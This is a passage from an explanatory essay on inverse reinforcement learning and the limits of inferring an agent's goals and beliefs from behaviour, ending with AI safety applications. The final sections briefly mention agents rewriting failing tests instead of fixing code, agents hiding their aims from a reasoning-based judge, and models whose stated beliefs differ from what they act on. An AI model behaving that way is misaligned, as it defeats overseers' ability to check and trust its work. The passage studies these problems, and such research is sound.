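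Even an observer who knows these probabilities exactly can't determine the rewards. If a reward function r fits the behavior, and h assigns any number at all to each state, then

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + h(s) − γ E[h(s′)]

fits too, where E averages over the next state s′. It follows from a theorem of Cao and colleagues that there are no other alternatives, so behavior leaves one free number for each state. More data from the same agent doesn't help, because, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses, the ambiguity is a fact about the model and not a defect of any method of estimation.

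The added terms work like a refundable deposit. Suppose someone decides each year, with equal probability, whether to live in the city or in the country, and has a discount factor of 0.9. They may like both equally. Setting h to 10 for the city and 0 for the country gives another explanation:

| Choice | Reward if they like both equally | Reward with a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the city | 0 | 1 |
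| Leave the city | 0 | 10 |
| Move to the city | 0 | −9 |
| Stay in the country | 0 | 0 |

With the deposit, the person enjoys city life but pays 9 to move in and gets 10 back on leaving. Since 10 next year is worth 9 today, they gain nothing by moving in. Staying another year yields 1 now and 10 a year later, which is worth the same as leaving now. So the person is indifferent between moving in and staying out, and between staying another year and leaving.

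Observing a less patient person would show which explanation is right. With a discount factor of 0.5, next year's 10 is worth only 5 today, so someone with the rewards in the last column would leave the city and not come back, while someone who likes both places equally would still be indifferent. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors, or in different environments, determines the rewards up to a constant, as long as the two problems differ enough. If the problems are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated frequencies can cause large errors in the rewards. The observer also has to know how patient each agent is and assume that both have the same rewards.

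When economists can observe only one agent, they often assume they know the reward for one action in each state. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialized fiction in which researchers assumed that readers who quit a story got a reward of zero from then on. They warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the inferred rewards will still fit the observed behavior perfectly but may predict the wrong behavior in new circumstances.

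### The unused gym membership

Weighting rewards by γᵗ keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time. Experiments suggest that *hyperbolic* discounting, with weights such as 1/(1 + t), describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. The rewards are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, and 30 for the benefits that follow. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. After joining, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

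A person who doesn't foresee this change will buy a membership and never use it. An observer who assumes consistent preferences would have to conclude that the person likes owning a membership. Skalse and Abate prove that even if the observer knows the right form of discounting, the behavior of agents who discount in such ways doesn't, in general, contain enough information to work out which policy would be best for them.

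### Any goal fits any policy

In the gym example, the observer knew what kind of mistake to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer about an agent's preferences if we assume nothing about its rationality. They define a *planner*, p, as the procedure that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blind spots. The observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation and has to work out p and R.

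Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner may produce the same policy whatever the reward. They also describe three simple pairs that fit any policy. For the doctor who treats everyone, these are:

| Planner | Reward | What the doctor would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for treating, 0 for not treating | Wants to treat everyone and does |
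| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for treating, 0 for not treating | Hates treating people and always does what they hate most |
| Indifferent: follows the same policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and treats everyone anyway |

The first pair uses the same trick as Shah's utility over histories. The second is a special case of a more general reversal. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p that responds to each reward function the way p responds to its negative. If p and R explain a policy, so do −p and −R. So for every sensible account of a person's goals, another account explains the same behavior by saying that the person wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it.

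This matters to anyone building a machine to help people get what they want. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

To see why, take the reward function with the largest gap between the best and the worst policy. If we reverse it, the worst policy becomes the best, so the machine's regrets under the original and the reversed function add up to the whole gap, and one of them must be at least half of it. The theorem gives no probability for this worst case, but without assumptions about the planner, watching the person cannot rule it out.

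### Why simplicity doesn't help

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given any planner and reward that fit, a program needs very little extra code to compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The greedy, perverse and indifferent pairs are all close to this minimum, because a few lines of code can build any of them from the policy.

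They also conjecture that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is more complex, because it would have to include how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and people even disagree with their own earlier judgments.

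The conjecture could be wrong. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behavior might work by planning toward goals, and the true explanation would then be about as simple as the three others. But it would only tie with them, and the version with both the planner and the reward reversed would still be in the tie, because reversing them adds almost nothing to a program's length.

Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this language would be unreasonable, though they admit nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs but would still allow a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy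 in others.

### What an observer can add

People often agree when they infer someone else's goals. Someone who sees a chess player lose a queen usually assumes that the player blundered, not that the player wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone can't establish them.

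Inverse reinforcement learning most often assumes that people are nearly rational and make random errors. This assumption leads to wrong conclusions when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A researcher can instead list the likely kinds of mistake and estimate their size. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models in repeated games. It estimates a model's preferences together with its discounting, its tendency to repeat itself, how often it looks only one step ahead, and how often it lapses. The method assumes particular rules for the game and a particular strategy for the model's partner, so it could misjudge the preferences of a model that acts on different expectations about its partner.

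Asking people what they want still requires assumptions. The policy in the theorem includes everything a person would say if asked, and a perverse planner could produce any of those answers. If a doctor says she treats patients because she fears missing a case, her statement becomes evidence of her goals once we assume that people usually answer such questions honestly.

An observer may also know how the agent works. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning that she matches his bet and they show their cards. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. These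 goals are opposites, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same call.

Alice's choice doesn't reveal whether she wants to win or lose, but her algorithm might. One version of the algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Someone who reads the algorithm could tell the two apart, if the variable called "P_win" really represents her chance of winning.

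### Known rewards and unknown beliefs

Players' goals are easier to see in a tennis match. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Axel Anderson, Jeremy Rosen, Rust and Kin-Ping Wong inferred what professionals believe about their own serves from the serve directions the players chose at each score. To do this, the researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and they restricted the form of the players' beliefs about how a serve's direction affects the chance of winning. The players didn't serve optimally, and the researchers argue that distorted beliefs were the reason.

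As in the experiment with paid reaches, a wrong assumption about the goal would distort the inferred beliefs. For example, if a player serves to the middle partly to spare a sore shoulder, the method would attribute the shoulder's effect to a mistaken belief about serves.

Economists call their version of inverse reinforcement learning *dynamic discrete choice* and have worked on it since the 1980s. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields use almost the same mathematics, and that both have far more unknowns than data when beliefs are unknown as well as rewards. With ten states and two actions, the choice frequencies provide ten numbers, but there are 201 unknowns: 20 rewards, 180 numbers describing beliefs about which state follows each action, and the discount factor.

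Researchers usually eliminate the 180 unknowns by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies. Some newer methods learn directly from records of what followed each action, without estimating those frequencies. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations, though less visibly. They also find relatively little work on whether people choose badly because they can't find the best option or because they have wrong beliefs.

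### Predictions that survive

An observer can sometimes predict behavior without knowing which explanation is true. Suppose that, in the example of the city and the country, the government starts paying people to live in the country. The payment adds the same amount to the same choices under both explanations, so the rewards still differ only by the deposit, and both explanations predict the same response. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues, among others, showing that important kinds of predictions about new circumstances are determined even when the rewards aren't.

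Predictions can fail when actions start to have different consequences. Suppose half of all attempts to move now fail. Someone who likes both places equally still has no preference, but someone with the deposit rewards now prefers trying to leave the city, because each attempt gives a reward of 10 even if it fails. Rawat and Rust give the example of engineers who infer a self-driving car's rewards from city traffic. If those rewards partly reflect how city traffic moves, the car may drive badly in the country.

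Restricting the form of the reward can help. Justin Fu and colleagues used a method that separates an agent's reward from a term like the deposit. They tested it on a simulated four-legged "ant", then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained only to imitate the original behavior failed completely, while one trained on the inferred reward learned to crawl. Their proof that the method finds the right reward assumes that the outcome of each action is certain and that the reward depends only on the state. The second assumption would exclude the deposit rewards, which depend on whether the person stays or moves.

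### How far behavior predicts an AI system

A safety researcher may care less about the true explanation of an AI system's behavior than about what the system will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much past behavior reveals about this. They assume that the system acts as if it maximized expected utility according to some model of cause and effect, and that the observer sees the utility it obtained. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the original environment.

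In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to get well. During training, 60% of patients get well with A and 40% with B. The researchers then consider using the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the training patients had. Two models of the disease that agree about everything in training can disagree about these patients:

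| Treatment | Patients who get well in training | With fixed blood pressure, first model | With fixed blood pressure, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 80% |

A system with the first model would choose A, and one with the second would choose B. Both have the same goal and a perfect record in training.

The training data limit what the system can believe. Of the 40% of patients who had that blood pressure anyway, all got well with A and half with B. Nobody knows how the other 60% would have done at that blood pressure, so the system may believe that A would help anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and B from 20% to 80%. In its view, A's advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points.

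Bellot and colleagues call a system *weakly predictable* if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. This system is neither. If that blood pressure had occurred in more than two thirds of the training patients, with the same success rates, the observer could have ruled out B.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, the range grows to between −55 and +88 points in one calculation. In another, the system may have its own idea of health, which agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows a patient is well, and the range is −64 to +82. If nobody knows how the system's goal relates to the intended one, the range is −100 to +100, and the training record is useless for this prediction. The same is true if the system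 learns that something has changed but not how. Observing the system in several environments narrows the range.

Even an observer who knows the system's goal cannot infer all of its beliefs from its behavior. Bellot and colleagues consider whether the system believes that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group, such as another gender. They prove that an observer cannot establish from any record of the system's behavior that it believes the patient would have done better or worse, or that it comes close to believing the patient would have done equally well.

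### False belief or different aim

Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents this as an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. The agent may have learned to want the place, or it may have wanted the coin and believed that coins are always there.

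Moving the coin once doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. A researcher could let the agent keep going after it reaches the old place and finds no coin. An agent that wants coins should then start looking elsewhere, while one that wants to reach the old place has no reason to. This test only works if the agent can learn from what it finds, which a simple network may be unable to do.

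The two explanations require different remedies. Better information corrects a false belief, but a system with a different aim would use that information to pursue its aim more effectively.

Researchers who test AI agents on longer tasks often classify failures roughly by whether the agent's aims or its beliefs were at fault. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses a language model to sort more than 3,600 failure records into categories that include "alignment", for agents that pursue the wrong objective or make things up, and "logic", for agents that reason from wrong beliefs. The model's classifications were highly consistent when it repeated the task (0.928, where 1 is perfect agreement). This does not show that they were correct, because a model that always mistook false beliefs for different aims would also be consistent. Such a mistake is possible when an agent rewrites a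 failing test instead of fixing the code, because the agent may want to pass by any means or may think the test is wrong.

*ConflictBench* (2026) has a judge decide whether an agent failed to protect people because it lacked the ability or because it had the wrong values. The judge relies on the agent's written reasoning and treats a remark about needing to appear compliant as one sign of wrong values. This assumes that the written reasoning shows what led to the action. An agent good at hiding its aims would leave such remarks out, and the judge might then attribute its failure to a lack of ability.

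*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compares the probabilities that language models report with the choices they make. Suppose a medical system reports the same 30% probability of illness for two groups of patients, but treats those who are really ill more often. Its choices must then depend on information that is missing from its reports. If the system's choices depend on the world only through its beliefs, the reported probabilities can't be the beliefs it acts on, and no utility function can reconcile its reports with its choices.

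A system can pass this test without reporting its real beliefs. For example, a system that treats every patient will pass no matter what probabilities it reports, because it makes the same choice for ill and healthy patients. Even if the reports are accurate, the researcher still has to infer the system's goals from its choices.

Looking inside the system could give more evidence. Alice's program had named variables, but a neural network has only numbers, so researchers have to work out what they represent. Bellot and colleagues cite work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that found representations of space and time in language models. For the agent that ignored the coin, a researcher could train a *probe*, a simple program that predicts the coin's position from the network's internal activity. If the probe's predictions are right while the agent runs past the coin, the agent is less likely to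 have a false belief about where the coin is.

That conclusion assumes the agent uses this information to decide where to go. The researcher can test this by changing the activity so that it represents a different position and seeing whether the agent changes direction. If it doesn't, the agent may want the place, or it may want the coin and rely on a fixed belief stored in another part of the network.

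Goals may be harder to find than beliefs about a coin's position. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends assuming that nobody can inspect or list all the goals learned by an AI system trained with current techniques, on the grounds that the necessary tools for reading networks don't exist yet and behavioral tests would be inadequate. A researcher who identifies one goal inside a network therefore can't assume that it is the only one.
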